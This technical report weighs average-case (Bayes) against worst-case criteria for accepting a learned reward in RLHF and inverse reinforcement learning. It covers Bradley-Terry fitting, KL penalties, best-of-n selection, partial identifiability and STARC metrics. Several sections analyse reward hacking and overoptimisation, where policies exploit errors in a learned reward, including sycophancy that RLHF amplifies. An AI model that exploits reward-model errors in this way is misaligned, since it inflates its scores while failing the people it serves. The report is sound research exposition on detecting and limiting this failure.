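# Worst-case and average-case criteria for accepting a learned reward

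## What is being judged, and what the two criteria range over

A learned reward is a function, fitted to human judgements or behaviour, that scores what an AI system does. Developers use one when they cannot write down what they want. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or for considerate driving, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer and show how they drive. A training procedure then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well.

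The learned reward function is an estimate of the true reward, the unknown function that would score outcomes as the people concerned want them scored. No amount of checking establishes that the two agree everywhere, so somebody has to decide whether the estimate is good enough to train or steer a system. Under an average-case criterion, they weight each possible true reward by its probability and pick the option with the best mean result. Under a worst-case criterion, they ignore the probabilities and pick the option whose worst result, over the true rewards still possible, is least bad. The two criteria can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

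### Fitting a reward

The most common evidence is a comparison between two outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in its title, RLHF, in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. A reward model is a learned reward that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually build it from a language model by attaching a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number.

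The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods went into ChatGPT, this step used about 33,000 prompts. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding five points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero is, which matters when someone asks for the "lowest possible value" of something.

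Demonstrations are the other main source, and inverse reinforcement learning is the method that uses them. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the standard assumption that in a situation s, an expert picks action a with probability proportional to exp(k·Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and k measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. One then looks for rewards under which the observed behaviour was likely. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that demonstrations are awkward evidence because people often do not behave the way they would want a machine to behave in their place.

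As of 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training process. In much of the rest, a program sets the reward by checking, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. The question of whether to accept a learned reward arises mostly in tasks where no such check exists.

### Optimising against it, and holding back

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or answers. Write π for the policy in training, π₀ for the reference policy (the system as it was before training on the learned reward) and r̂ for the learned reward. The usual objective is to maximise

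average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt and y an answer drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence: take the answers the new policy gives, compute for each the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average. The result is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy puts weight on answers the reference policy hardly ever gave.

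In the exact solution to this problem, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r̂/β). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from this result. A one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, where the learned reward largely determines the output.

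The penalty is there because the learned reward is most trustworthy near the behaviour on which people gave their judgements. How much protection it gives depends on the errors in that reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the learned score as true utility plus an error. If both are light-tailed (very large values are exponentially rare), the error is independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets true utility rise without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an enormous score, almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, and no more true utility than the reference policy. Such a policy very rarely gives a hugely overrated answer, so it diverges little from the reference policy, but the answer's score is high enough to dominate the average. Their tests on two open reward models mostly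 pointed to light tails, which is reassuring, but they also think the independence assumption fails in practice.

Best-of-n selection uses a learned reward without further training. The system draws n answers from the reference policy, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring answer, so n controls how strongly the reward is optimized. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 for n = 16, and that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. The divergence bound can be well above the true value, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. With two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the bound grows without limit as n increases.

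The two methods work differently, but *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that they are equivalent for long answers, provided n grows exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends this connection to a wider class of models. Both methods also share a weakness, because picking the highest score favours answers that were scored too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, an effect known as overoptimisation.

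A learned reward should be accepted or rejected together with a proposed use, because whether it is good enough depends on how strongly the system will optimize it. A reward that is harmless at n = 4 may do damage at n = 10,000.

### Value, regret, prior and posterior

The value of a policy π under a reward r, written J(π, r), is the expected total reward that π collects. For a language model that answers single prompts, it is the average score of its answers. Training raises J(π, r̂), but people care about J(π, r) for the true r, whichever function that is.

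Regret measures the same thing against the best that was on offer:

Regret(π, r) = (largest J(π′, r) over all available policies π′) − J(π, r).

If the best available policy is worth 8 under r and the chosen one is worth 5, the regret is the difference, 3. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use this definition for planning problems in which the user has only partly specified the reward. Regret is never negative, and it depends on which policies are available, so adding a policy better than the current best raises the regret of all the others. The missing zero point affects value but not regret, because a constant added to every answer's score cancels in the subtraction.

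A prior, p(r), assigns a probability to each possible true reward before the data come in. A posterior, p(r | D), is the same list after the data D, updated by Bayes' rule:

p(r | D) = p(D | r) · p(r) / p(D).

Suppose two candidate rewards start out equally probable. The first scores answer A one point higher than answer B, and the second scores them equally. A person then prefers A. That choice has a probability of 73% under the first reward and 50% under the second, so the posterior probability of the first rises from 50% to 59%. Ten independent judgements that all favour A would bring it to about 98%.

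Ordinary reward modelling keeps only the single best-fitting function, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a reward model of this kind does not record how uncertain its scores are. Bajgar and colleagues instead recover an approximate posterior, so that a policy can take account of the other rewards that fit the same behaviour. Regan and Boutilier use a set of feasible rewards, constrained by what the user has said so far, without assigning probabilities to its members. Such a set is enough for a worst-case criterion, but an average-case criterion needs something like the posterior.

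### Four things to average over

People often speak of average-case or worst-case performance without saying which quantity varies. For a learned reward, at least four quantities could vary, and choosing the average or worst case over one doesn't determine which to use for the others.

The first is the true reward. The policy and the situations stay fixed, while the function that the people concerned would use to score the outcome varies. Exactly one such function is correct, but the decision maker does not know which.

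Situations, or prompts, can vary as well. Standard training maximizes a mean over prompts. The usual test of a reward model, accuracy, is also a mean: the share of answer pairs that the model ranks as people do. Such means can hide rare but severe failures. A system whose answers are worth 1 on 99 prompts out of 100 and −50 on the other still averages 0.49.

The criteria can also cover policies that someone may later train on the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and used them to train new policies from scratch. Their main test was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a known true reward and fifty retraining runs for each configuration. When the original policy trained for more steps between rounds of comparisons, it performed better but the new policies performed worse. This is probably because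 a skilled policy produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model saw few examples of the poor and intermediate behaviour that a new policy goes through as it learns. The setting was small, and the effect of extra training did not clearly reappear in their simpler grid environments.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that corrected rewards mostly still worked when new policies were trained on them, but in a glucose-monitoring task performance fell when the new policy trained for much longer than the original. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly trains a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that policy tends to produce. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's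 answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

Finally, people differ in their preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting one reward to everybody's comparisons implicitly averages their preferences, weighting each group by its share of the data. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity; the resulting model produced very positive text but did not favour brevity. The paper's alternative fits a reward per group and maximises the value for the group that does worst. *MPO* (2025) connects this objective to the more familiar weighted sum of group rewards, which becomes the worst-group objective when the weights are chosen as unfavourably as possible.

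A list of groups with weights has the same form as a list of possible true rewards with probabilities, but all the groups exist, while only one of the possible rewards is the true one. If the system serves any group badly, real people suffer for it. A policy that guards against the worst possible reward may be guarding against a case that isn't real. An argument for protecting the worst-off group therefore doesn't, by itself, justify worst-case reasoning about an unknown reward.

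The ranges also interact. If a designer averages over prompts and takes the worst case over true rewards, an adversary who must pick one reward for all prompts can do less harm than one who may pick a different reward for each. Regan and Boutilier met the same issue in planning over time, where letting the reward change at every step "grants the adversary too much power". Anyone making a worst-case claim needs to state which adversary they assume.

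The rest of this report is mostly about the true reward. The discussion of goal misgeneralisation covers situations separately, and later policies and differing groups come up where they change the answer.

### A small decision

The table below gives a running example. A developer has fitted a reward, which is either sound or flawed, and must choose how to use it.

| | Reward is sound | Reward is flawed |
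|---|---:|---:|
| Full use | 10 | −20 |
| Limited use | 6 | −2 |
| Keep the current system | 0 | 0 |

Each number is a value under the true reward, in arbitrary units. Full use might mean training with a small β, and limited use might mean training with a large β or using best-of-n with a small n. Comparisons can't determine a zero point, so the current system, which is the reference policy, is set to 0 in both columns. The other entries are gains and losses relative to keeping that system. The columns have no probabilities assigned to them.

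### Deciding before deployment

A developer in the middle of training can also gather more information, an option this table leaves out. Kaufmann and colleagues describe RLHF as a loop of asking people about current behaviour, refitting the reward, and training the policy further. According to Lambert, leading models go through many such rounds. If the reward goes wrong in one round, the policy starts producing answers that people dislike. The next batch of comparisons can correct the reward, so a mistake mostly wastes labelling and computing time.

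A criterion can also be used to choose questions. Regan and Boutilier ask the user whether the reward for some action is at least a given amount. Each answer tightens one bound on the feasible set, and their procedure uses the current worst-case regret to choose which bound to ask about next. Pessimism does little harm in this role because it only affects which questions are asked.

Before deployment, the developer has only the evidence collected so far. The developer could add a row for "delay and collect more comparisons", and often should, but eventually someone must choose among the other rows. That choice then affects users in situations the comparisons did not cover.

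A deployed language model may answer millions of prompts, so good and bad luck across prompts will largely even out, and the mean over prompts will be close to what users as a whole get. But a flaw in the learned reward does not even out in this way, because the same reward shaped the policy behind every answer. In the table, full use yields either 10 or −20, however many prompts the model answers.

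The entries in the table should account for how long the loss lasts, which has to be estimated before any criterion is applied to them. A developer who can spot a flawed reward within a week and restore the old system faces an outcome better than −20, while one who cannot may face a worse one.

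## What the data leave open about the true reward

The developer's table has one column for a sound reward and one for a flawed one. In practice there are far more than two candidates, because any reward that explains the recorded judgements as well as the fitted one could be the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call these candidates the feasible set. Each piece of feedback constrains the set. "This demonstrator behaves optimally" rules out every reward under which some other policy would do better, and "A is better than B" rules out every reward that scores B above A. If unlimited feedback of the same kind would still leave several rewards in the set, the true reward is only partially identified. Economists also face partial identification when they estimate treatment effects.

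### Differences that don't matter

Many of the candidate rewards differ in ways that don't affect how they rank policies. For example, doubling a reward doubles every policy's value but leaves the ranking the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace r(s, a, s′) by

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Along any path the added terms cancel, since whatever the system gains on entering a state it pays back on leaving. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, and that is the same for every policy. For a language model that answers single prompts, the counterpart is the missing zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting either the comparisons or the ranking of policies.

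Another change moves reward between the possible results of an action. If an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, a reward of 4 for X and 0 for Y has the same mean as a reward of 2 for each. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this change S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of shaping, redistribution and rescaling.

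Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it matters when there are several candidate rewards. The rescaled candidate counts for ten times as much in an average over candidates, and its regrets are ten times as large in a worst-case comparison. Both criteria therefore need a fixed scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, the assumed noise sets the scale, because a 73% preference corresponds to a gap of one point. Oddly, this means noisy comparisons of this kind reveal more about the reward than error-free ones would, as Skalse and colleagues prove.

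### Differences that change the decision

Suppose people always choose A over B and B over C. Their choices show only the order of the three options. B might be nearly as good as A or barely better than C, so we can't tell from the data whether getting B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C.

Demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator leave a similar gap, because they show which actions are best but reveal little about how bad the others are. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) avoids such degenerate rewards by choosing the candidate under which the demonstrators outperform a policy known to be much worse by the widest margin. This yields a usable reward, but it relies on information that comes from the choice of the bad policy rather than from the demonstrations.

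The data determine much more if the demonstrator instead picks actions with probability proportional to exp(k·Q), the standard assumption described earlier. Skalse and Abate show that unlimited demonstrations then determine the ranking of all policies, as long as the system stays in the environment where people gave the demonstrations.

The second condition matters a great deal. For example, on a slippery grid, an attempt to move right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. One reward pays 1 for any rightward movement, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any leftward movement. Another pays −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward movement. Both pay an average of 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left, so no demonstration on this grid can distinguish them. On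 a dry grid, where every move succeeds, the first reward sends the agent right and the second sends it left. Skalse and Abate (2024) use a pair of this sort in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and Skalse and colleagues prove the general version, that wherever the dynamics of the two environments differ, the average reward in the new one could be anything. This particular ambiguity arises only if the reward can depend on where an action leads, and not just on the current state and the action.

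How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Lazzati and Metelli assign a loss to each use, such as regret for planning. They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss over the feasible set the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. A value of zero means that some choice has no loss under any remaining candidate. If the value is large, every available choice does badly under some candidate, so the developer needs other feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee. Most existing methods don't compute this value. They return an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward.

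### When people don't choose as the model assumes

All of this assumes that the model of how rewards lead to choices is correct. If that model is wrong, the true reward may lie outside the feasible set.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, so it can't represent preferences that run in a circle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. The log-odds of people's choices favour a and b over c and d when averaged across the pairs that compare one group with the other, weighting answers by how often the starting model gives them. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are higher on average for c and d, even with unlimited data.

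When people disagree, a single reward blends their preferences, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the blend depends partly on how the developer sampled the pairs. Pairwise comparisons also can't always show what the disagreement is. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet the answer nobody ranks last is B in the first population and A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that people must rank at least three answers together for the mix of preferences to be identified.

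Inverse reinforcement learning looks more fragile still. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can travel to a goal directly or by way of a stop. Whatever the original reward, we can add 90 for reaching the stop and subtract 100 for the step from the stop to the goal without changing the behaviour of an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. At a discount factor of 0.91, the same change makes the detour one point worse. With 9,000 and 10,000 in place of 90 and 100, it makes the detour 100 points worse. So however small the error in the assumed discount factor, some reward that fits the behaviour perfectly will be badly wrong. The same holds for small errors in the assumed dynamics of the environment. But an error in k, the demonstrator's reliability, doesn't harm the ranking of policies.

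These theorems are themselves worst-case statements. One bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them, and the pair above relies on large reward values that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate note that their framework also allows a more probabilistic analysis, for instance one limited to simple rewards when the true reward is probably simple and the learning method favours simplicity. Experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite in their longer paper, give some reason for optimism. Wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors fell as the models improved. Learning the model of behaviour and the reward together from one set of data does not easily solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a method which looks for the simplest combined explanation will always face degenerate solutions.

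### What more data would cure

| Problem | Effect of more data of the same kind | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error: too few judgements, so the scores are noisy | Cures it | |
| Poor coverage: few judgements on the answers the new policy will give | Helps slowly | Judgements on those answers |
| Partial identification: several rewards predict the same judgements | None | Another kind of feedback, or feedback from another environment |
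| Misspecification: people don't choose as the model assumes | More confidence in a wrong answer | A better model of choice |

Partial identification persists however many judgements are collected. If two rewards give every possible judgement the same probability, then by Bayes' rule each new judgement multiplies both rewards' probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio in the posterior stays the same as in the prior. An average-case decision between them therefore always depends on the prior, while a worst-case decision must always allow for both. Adding a source that distinguishes rewards the first cannot can help. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, if neither already contains the other's information.

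Coverage is an intermediate case. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers does not converge to the right parameters for a later policy's answers. The paper's method refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to recorded answers that the current policy tends to produce. This clearly improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new judgements. But reweighting can't supply judgements on answers that are missing from the data.

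### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A useful distance between rewards has to distinguish harmless differences from disastrous ones. L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, doesn't do this. For example, r and 100r can be far apart even though they lead to the same decisions, and 0.001r and −0.001r are close together even though they rank options in opposite orders.

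Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore standardise both rewards before comparing them. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and covers a family of metrics, all with the same steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each reward by one representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to fix any policy and replace r(s, a, s′) by the average, over possible next states, of r(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′), where V(s) is the total reward that policy would collect from s onwards.
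2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its size, so that rescaling no longer matters. If the result is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. **Take the distance** between the two standardised rewards.

For a single choice among three answers, canonicalising can be as simple as subtracting the mean. True scores of 8, 5 and 2 become 3, 0 and −3, and dividing by their L2 norm gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Learned scores of 21, 15 and 9 give the same three numbers, so their distance from the true scores is zero. Learned scores of 2, 8 and 5 become −0.71, 0.71 and 0. Their distance is 0.87, measured as half the L2 distance, a common choice because it runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. A reward that gives every policy the same value is at a distance of 0.5 from any reward that does not.

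The point of the construction is its link to regret. With r and r̂ as before, write range(r) for the difference in value between the best and worst policies under the true reward. A distance d bounds worst-case regret from above if there is a constant U such that, for all pairs of rewards and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J(π₂, r̂) ≥ J(π₁, r̂),

J(π₁, r) − J(π₂, r) ≤ U · range(r) · d(r, r̂).

When the distance is small, no switch that the learned reward favours can lose more than a small share of range(r). The distance also bounds worst-case regret from below if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, some switch that the learned reward favours loses at least L · range(r) · d(r, r̂). A large distance then means that the learned reward favours at least one seriously harmful switch. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric gives both bounds, and that any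 other distance with both bounds differs from STARC metrics only by constant factors.

The earlier EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives neither bound. It removes the effects of potential shaping and scale but not of S′-redistribution. The upper bound fails because two opposite rewards can be scaled down and each given the same large component, which redistribution makes irrelevant to every policy. After normalisation this component dominates, so the EPIC distance is close to zero even though the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other. The lower bound fails for two reward functions that give reward only for one action in one state but divide it differently among the possible next states. In any environment, both rank policies by how much they use that action, yet EPIC assigns them a nonzero distance.

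Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC, but it is relative to the L2 norm of the true reward. That norm can be enormous even when range(r) is tiny, so a loss that is small relative to it may still be as large as any policy could incur. EPIC does have the advantage of requiring no knowledge of how the environment behaves. EPIC and STARC also performed more similarly in practice than the theorems might suggest. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric.

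STARC is of limited use for deciding whether to accept a reward, because computing the distance to the true reward requires knowing the true reward. Researchers can use it to test learning methods on problems with known answers, or to work out how far apart the members of a feasible set are. The sensitivity results above use it in the second way. Skalse and Abate show that with any error in the discount factor, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which a reward indifferent between all policies would achieve. Estimates in large environments are also rough. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance was 0.90 for a reward that should have been at distance zero, and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a fixed acceptance threshold would have been meaningless.

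### Small average error, large regret

A low average error can guarantee little, as a case with one prompt and two answers shows. The reference policy gives answer A 9,999 times in 10,000 and answer B once. The learned reward scores A at 0, which is correct, and B at 10, although B's true reward is −20.

The error on B is 30 points, and B turns up once in 10,000 answers, so the average error is 0.003. Only about one in 5,000 pairs of answers drawn from the reference policy compares A with B, so a developer could easily collect several thousand comparisons without seeing the mistake. However, the learned reward's STARC distance from the true reward is 1, the maximum, because it ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

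The formulas for best-of-n selection and for training with a KL penalty β give the following results:

| Use of the learned reward | Share of answer B | Average learned score | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Best of 4 | 0.04% | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| Training, β = 2 | 1.5% | 0.15 | −0.29 |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 6.3 | −12.6 |
| Training, β = 1 | 69% | 6.9 | −13.8 |
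| Training, β = 0.5 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | −20.0 |

Always giving answer A would be worth 0, so the regret is the last column without the minus sign. The bottom row matches the "full use" row of the developer's table, where the learned reward predicts a value of 10 but the actual value is −20 if that reward is flawed. Halving β from 2 to 1 raises the regret almost fiftyfold, even though the learned reward and its error on the data stay the same.

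The weight on the error has changed. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which judging a reward by the policy it produces amounts to measuring its errors on the reference data with exponential weights. At β = 1, answer B is about 6,900 times as common as before, and the average error rises from 0.003 to about 21. Bounds based on coverage limit the damage by limiting how many times more common an answer can become. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference in prediction quality between the training data and the optimised policy's answers.

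The same thing happens with real language models. Razin and colleagues compared reward models by their accuracy on two sets of answers, one from the policy about to be trained and one from a standard dataset. Training worked poorly with reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own answers, and it tended to raise the learned score while lowering true quality. Averages can also hide the problem from anyone measuring it during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing mean scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most, and compares full score distributions instead. Testing on the policy's own answers is clearly better than testing on old data, but each round of optimisation produces a new policy, and the answers that matter most may be ones the current policy almost never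 gives.

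## Averaging over possible rewards: Bayes risk and the prior

Statisticians call the average-case criterion the Bayes criterion. A developer who wants to use it needs a set of possible true rewards, a probability for each, and the value of every available policy under every reward. There are four steps:

1. Choose a prior p(r) over the possible true rewards.
2. Update it with the data D to get the posterior p(r | D).
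3. For each policy π, average its value J(π, r) over the posterior.
4. Choose the policy with the highest average.

*Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) separates computing the posterior from finding the best policy, so the same posterior can be used for several decisions.

Textbooks usually put this in terms of losses, and for a learned reward the natural loss is regret. A decision procedure is a plan, fixed in advance, that assigns an action to every possible dataset. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, define the risk of a decision procedure as its expected loss when a particular state of the world is the true one. Its Bayes risk is the average of that risk over the prior. The Bayes risk is also an average of posterior expected losses over the possible datasets, so the developer can minimise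 it without writing out the whole plan, by waiting for the data and then choosing the action with the smallest posterior expected loss.

### One averaged reward is enough

Averaging over thousands of candidate rewards sounds expensive, but for a one-off choice there is a shortcut. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that reflect how often the policy reaches each state or gives each answer. The weights depend on the policy and not on the reward, so

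average over r of J(π, r) = J(π, r̄),

where r̄ is the posterior mean reward, which scores each outcome with the average of the candidates' scores. The developer can therefore average the rewards first and train one policy on the result.

Minimising expected regret gives the same ranking. The expected regret of π is

(average over r of the largest J(π′, r)) − J(π, r̄),

and the first term is the same for every policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for rewards inferred from demonstrations, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the same argument.

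Suppose the data leave two rewards possible, with posterior probabilities of 60% and 40%:

| | Reward 1 (60%) | Reward 2 (40%) | Mean value | Expected regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer A | 10 | −5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Answer B | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Answer C | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 6.0 |

The last two columns add up to 9.2 in every row, which is what the developer would get on average if they knew the true reward before choosing. Answer B is best on both measures, although it isn't the best answer under either reward. A developer who kept only the most probable reward would have chosen A. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that methods that infer a posterior over rewards often optimise for just the mean or just the most probable reward. Of these two, only optimising for the mean guarantees the best choice on both measures.

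The equivalence still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty is the same whichever reward is true. It fails if the decision maker cares about something other than the average, such as staying above some minimum value, or can learn more before acting. For example, the mean is 5 both when people certainly value an outcome at 5 and when they are equally likely to value it at 0 or 10, but it is worth asking them only in the second case.

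Choi and Kim argue in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy for the mean reward can contradict the demonstrations. In their example, five states lie in a row, with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other always jumps to the left end. The best policy for the true reward uses the first action everywhere, and the demonstrator follows it. But the best policy for the posterior mean reward stays at the left end once it is there, and under a uniform prior it also jumps back from the neighbouring state. The most probable reward gives the correct policy. Part of the reason must be that the candidate rewards had to lie between 0 and 1. The true reward at the right end is at the upper limit, so averaging can only lower the estimate there.

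This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which is about average regret over the posterior, not regret under one reward picked for an example. Choi and Kim's grid-world experiments are harder to dismiss. Their true rewards came from the same Gaussian prior that the methods used, yet the most probable reward led to better policies than the posterior mean in all four settings that allow a comparison. In one setting its average loss was 0.16, against 2.21 for the mean, though the gap was small in the other three. An exact posterior mean can't do worse on average if the model is right, so the result must have another explanation. The mean came from approximate sampling, the assumed model of the demonstrator allowed for mistakes that an expert may not have made, and each figure averages only ten datasets. I can't tell which of these explains the result, but it suggests that using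 the posterior mean as a shortcut requires a good posterior.

### The developer's table

Let p be the probability that the reward is flawed. In the developer's table, full use is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p on average, limited use is worth 6 − 8p, and keeping the current system is worth 0. Full use is best when p is below 2/11, or about 18%. Limited use is best when p is between 2/11 and 3/4, and keeping the current system is best when p is above 3/4.

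Each cell below gives the expected value, followed by the expected regret:

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full use | 7.0 / 2.0 | −5.0 / 10.0 | −17.0 / 18.0 |
| Limited use | 5.2 / 3.8 | 2.0 / 3.0 | −1.2 / 2.2 |
| Keep the current system | 0 / 9.0 | 0 / 5.0 | 0 / 1.0 |

The smallest regret in each column is also the most that the developer should give up to find out for certain whether the reward is flawed, which is 3 units at p = 0.5.

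Averaging still takes disasters into account. If full use of a flawed reward caused a loss of 2,000 units instead of 20, full use would be best only when p was below about 0.2%. But the developer would then have to tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, which few people can do with any confidence.

### Why average at all

One argument for expected value starts from rules about preference. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that a person choosing between gambles with known probabilities can compare any two of them and has no circular preferences. They also assumed that a small enough change in probabilities won't reverse a strict preference, and that mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third won't change the preference between them. Anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. Savage extended the result in 1954 to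 choices without known probabilities, where similar axioms imply that the person acts as if they had both utilities and probabilities.

The most disputed of Savage's axioms is the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. For example, if a regulator may block the launch whatever the developer decides, the choice between full and limited use shouldn't depend on how bad a blocked launch would be. Some people reject the principle when they can't put a number on the probabilities, even though it seems hard to deny. Decision rules that use sets of priors are meant for these people.

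The axioms also allow very different values of p. A developer who puts it at 1% and one who puts it at 99% can both satisfy all of them. The numbers in the table also have to be utilities, meaning that they reflect how people would rank gambles. But the Bradley-Terry scale comes from how consistently people choose between two answers, so someone might not be indifferent between a certain gain of two points on that scale and an even chance of gaining four.

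Abraham Wald's complete-class theorem supports the Bayes criterion without axioms about belief. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state of the world and lower in at least one. A procedure is admissible if no other dominates it. Duanmu and Roy explain that every admissible procedure minimises Bayes risk for some prior when there are finitely many states and all losses are finite. Conversely, any procedure that minimises Bayes risk for a prior with positive probability on every state is admissible.

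The theorem includes random choices among the available procedures as procedures themselves. This matters if the developer's table also has a partial rollout, worth 3 if the reward is sound and −1.5 if it is flawed. None of the existing rows dominates the partial rollout, but a coin toss between limited use and the current system does, because it yields 3 on average if the reward is sound and −1 if it is flawed. No value of p makes the partial rollout best, because it beats the current system only when p is below 2/3 and beats limited use only when p is above 6/7.

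The theorem needs further conditions when there are infinitely many possible states. In one version that Duanmu and Roy review, the possible states and the possible actions each form a closed and bounded set, the loss and the probability of the data vary continuously, and every procedure has a continuous risk function. A reward over a finite list of answers can satisfy conditions like these if its scores are bounded, since values and Bradley-Terry probabilities change smoothly with the scores. The theorem can fail without such conditions. For example, the standard estimate of the mean of a normal distribution is admissible but isn't Bayes under any prior. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, recover the link in general, but only by allowing priors that give some states an infinitely small probability.

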